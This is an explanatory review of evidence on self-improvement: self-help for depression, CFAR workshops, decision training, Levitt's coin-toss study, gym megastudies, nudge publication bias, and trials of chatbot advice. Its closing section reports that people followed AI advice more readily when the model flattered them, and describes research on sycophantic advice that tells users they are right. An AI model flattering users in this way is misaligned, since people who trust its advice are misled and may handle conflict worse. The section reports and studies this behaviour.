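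Later results are more modest. *Self-Guided Psychological Treatment for Depressive Symptoms*, a 2011 meta-analysis, covers people who used self-help materials without a therapist. Four to six months later, their advantage over the comparison groups was small and could have been due to chance (d = 0.18). At eight to twelve months, it was slightly larger and statistically significant (d = 0.27). Overall, about one in every six or seven users benefited who would not have otherwise, which is still useful for a treatment that needs no therapist.

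These trials mostly measured depression with symptom questionnaires. Self-report is less of a weakness here than in studies of decision-making, because depression is largely a matter of how a person feels, while people can wrongly believe they decide well.

General success books such as *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People* don't seem to have a comparable set of trials. They are also harder to test, because a depression book has one aim that researchers agree fairly well on how to measure, while the author of a book that promises effectiveness at work, at home and in friendship can always point to something that improved. The depression results give little reason to trust such books, because *Feeling Good* teaches the methods of an established therapy to people who know what their problem is.

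### Four days of rationality training

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American non-profit organisation, runs four-day workshops on reasoning, habits and getting things done. Its programme is close to what popular books on thinking promise. CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) compared participants' survey answers from shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 took the second. The table shows some of the changes, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

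| What participants reported | Change after about a year (d) |
|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects effectively | 0.45* |
| Emotions helping more than hindering | 0.41* |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36* |
| Happiness | 0.19* |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | 0.17* |
| Income | 0.05 |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10 |

The largest gains were on questions where a workshop graduate would know the approved answer. Keys makes this point about the first two rows, since the workshops teach people to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful. Income and working hours are less open to interpretation, and neither changed detectably. Income could still have risen modestly, since a rough calculation puts the true change anywhere from a slight fall to a gain of 0.16 standard deviations. A year is also a short time for better decisions to affect someone's salary.

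The survey was a poor test of reasoning. To avoid practice effects, half the participants answered each question on bias before the workshop and the other half answered it afterwards. On three of the four biases tested, participants showed no measurable error even before the workshop. The question for the fourth was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, who looks at George, who is unmarried. It asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one, and the answer is yes whether or not Anne is married. Of those asked before the workshop, 34 percent got it right, compared with 43 percent of those asked afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

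Without a comparison group, nobody knows how much these people would have changed anyway, but Keys found some indirect evidence. People who answered after six months had improved about as much as those who answered after 15. If they had been steadily growing happier for other reasons, we would expect the later group to have improved more. Extra effort to reach non-responders raised the response rate for the last two workshops to 88 percent, and the average gain among respondents from those workshops was the same as in the whole sample. The check for regression to the mean was much weaker. Keys asked CFAR's staff whether people tend to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives, and the staff leaned slightly towards a high one.

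CFAR ran a small randomised trial in 2012. Keys says the trial also found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they can solve problems, but gives no figures. CFAR decided against a control group for the later study because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. The organisation's researcher, in a LessWrong comment signed "Dan from CFAR", describes the standard psychological measures mainly as a sanity check on whether the workshop does anything.

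Other organisations have run randomised trials of broad programmes. LSE's *Course can make you happier than getting married or finding a job* (2020) reports a trial of Exploring What Matters, a course by the charity Action for Happiness in which volunteers lead eight weekly sessions. Participants' life satisfaction rose, relative to a control group, by more than it typically does when people find a partner or a job. This is better evidence than a before-and-after survey, though it still depends on self-report. Some of the benefit may also come from meeting other people every week rather than from what the course teaches.

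### Do better decision-makers have happier lives?

Johannes Siebert, a decision researcher, has studied more directly whether good decision-making makes people more satisfied with life. *Essays on Proactive Decision-Making* (Rolf, 2022) includes two studies of "proactive" decision-making that Rolf wrote with Siebert and Reinhard Kunz. Proactive decision-making means working out one's objectives, looking for information and alternatives, and seeking out decisions before they become urgent.

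The first study surveyed 1,300 people once. Those who rated themselves as more proactive decision-makers were also more satisfied with their decisions and more confident in their abilities, which in turn were linked to greater satisfaction with life. A single survey can't show whether good decisions improved people's lives or whether people whose lives were going well thought better of their own decisions.

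The second study did test training, following 921 people through three courses lasting four weeks to four months and comparing them with students who had not taken one. After the courses, people rated their decision-making skills higher (5.42 on a seven-point scale, up from 5.23) and were more satisfied with their decisions. Both effects were small (d = 0.25 and 0.22). The comparison students' ratings didn't change. In a group of 77 students, the gains remained about a year later.

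The participants' scores for taking the initiative and striving for improvement stayed the same, so they didn't simply rate themselves higher on everything. But the questionnaire included questions about whether people identified their objectives systematically, which the courses had taught them to do. Classmates' ratings of 114 students roughly matched the students' own, but the classmates rated them only after the course, so those ratings can't show whether the students improved. The researchers also did not assign people to the courses at random.

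The training study did not measure life satisfaction. But MCI, the Austrian business school where Siebert teaches, combines the two studies on its website and tells prospective students that taking his courses makes people more satisfied with their lives.

Some arithmetic shows how small the benefit might be even if the reasoning were right. Suppose that a difference of one standard deviation in decision-making skill causes a difference of 0.3 in life satisfaction (a made-up figure). The courses raised skill by 0.25:

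0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075

That is a gain of 0.15 points on a ten-point life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of two points. A trial would need about 2,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

### Quitting on the toss of a coin

In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2021) used a coin toss to randomise major life decisions. People who were struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, tossed a virtual coin on a website. One side meant they should make the change, and the other meant they should leave things as they were.

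Participants didn't have to follow the coin toss, but on important decisions, those assigned to make a change were more likely to do so. Six months later, they were also happier and more satisfied with their decision than those assigned to carry on as before. Because the assignment was random, the difference can't simply reflect people quitting when they had something better lined up.

If people judge their options accurately, someone who can't choose between two should be about equally happy with either. Levitt's result suggests that undecided people tend to undervalue change. His rule of thumb is that people who cannot decide should choose the option that represents a change (*Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo*, 2020).

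Levitt also said that "we would all be better off if we did more quitting", which goes well beyond the experiment. The participants were so torn that they were willing to consult a coin. People who were content in their jobs had no reason to take part, and those who were sure they wanted to leave had probably already left. Levitt also relied largely on participants' own accounts of what they did and how they felt. If people who regretted making a change were less likely to answer the later survey, the results would overstate the benefits of change. After six months, participants may also have been enjoying having left a job without yet knowing how it would affect their careers.

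An average across many kinds of decisions can also hide large differences between them. A shop owner who can't decide whether to sell up and move to Portugal can reasonably start from the base rate that change worked out well on average for other undecided people, but should give more weight to particular facts about the shop or Portugal.

### What experts expect and what trials find

Gym attendance is a good test of advice about habits, because the gym records every visit. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues describe an experiment with 61,293 members of an American fitness chain. Thirty scientists, working in small teams, designed 54 four-week digital programmes to encourage exercise. The researchers could compare the programmes directly because they tested them all in the same population with the same measure.

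About 45 percent of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9 and 27 percent. Collins, in *Megastudy scepticism*, converts this into 0.14 to 0.40 extra visits a week, on top of an average of 1.48 in the control group. At the lower end, that is one extra visit every seven weeks. The most successful programme gave small rewards to people who came back after missing a planned workout. Its measured effect is probably too high, since the best result out of more than 50 is usually partly due to luck. Only 8 percent of the programmes had a measurable effect on behaviour after the four weeks ended.

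Experts could not tell in advance which programmes would work. The psychologist Angela Duckworth, one of the study's leaders, had thought that encouraging people to see exercise as fun would succeed, but it hardly increased gym visits, according to Arkansas Online's *A penny for your squats*. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares predictions by 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies with the assumption that no programme would have any effect. That assumption was wrong for nearly half the programmes, but the practitioners' predictions were no more accurate because they greatly overestimated the programmes' effects.

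Published research may be one reason experts expect so much. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. DellaVigna and Linos also obtained the complete records of two large American units that test nudges for government agencies. The average effect across these 126 trials, which covered 23 million people and included trials that found nothing, was 1.4 percentage points.

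They attribute most of the gap to publication bias. Suppose every nudge truly adds 1.4 points, but each trial is so small that its result is typically off by four points. A result would then have to reach about 7.8 points to be statistically significant. Only about one trial in 20 would reach that threshold, and those trials would show an average gain of 9.5 points. If only those trials were published, readers would think nudges were nearly seven times as effective as they are.

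An effect of 1.4 points can still be worthwhile when a letter costs a few pence and goes to a million people, but it matters much less to someone who has spent several evenings reading a book. The gym study and the nudge trials did not test mental models, but they are a reason to expect less from any technique whose reputation comes from its published successes.

### Personal advice from a chatbot

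People can now ask an AI system for advice about their own situation instead of looking for a general principle in a book. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied such advice in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They randomly assigned 2,302 people to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Most people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies and interests.

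Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of those who had talked about hobbies. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60 percent said they had followed it. People were slightly more likely to say they had followed the advice when the model had personal information about them (77.7 percent, compared with 73.6 percent when it did not).

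Discussing a problem did not improve people's well-being. Immediately after the conversation, they felt slightly worse than people who had talked about hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. By the follow-up, the two groups felt about the same. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

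The trial makes a large average benefit over ordinary conversation unlikely, but it could not have detected a small one. People who followed the advice scored 0.11 higher on the researchers' scale than those who didn't. Discussing a problem raised the share who followed advice by 16 percentage points, so even if following it caused the whole difference, the group's average would have risen by only about 0.02 (0.16 × 0.11). The trial also tested only a single conversation, and career advice may take much longer than three weeks to help. Newer models may give better advice than GPT-4o did.

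The institute doesn't seem to have published a follow-up trial. The nearest successor is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people discussed relationships with an AI system every day for five days, on topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained friendship. The AI remembered earlier conversations with some participants, had survey answers from others, and had neither for the rest. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. Everyone received advice from an AI, so the study can't show whether the advice improved their relationships.

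An adviser that people follow this readily could do harm if it mostly tells them they are right. In the AI Security Institute's trial, people were more likely to follow the advice when the model had flattered them, although the researchers did not deliberately vary flattery. Stanford (2026) describes research by Myra Cheng and colleagues on advice that tells people they are right. Friction with others can be good for a relationship, and Cheng worries that such advice will make people worse at handling it. The team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. This resembles the advice to reconsider a first impression, except that the user doesn't have to remember it.
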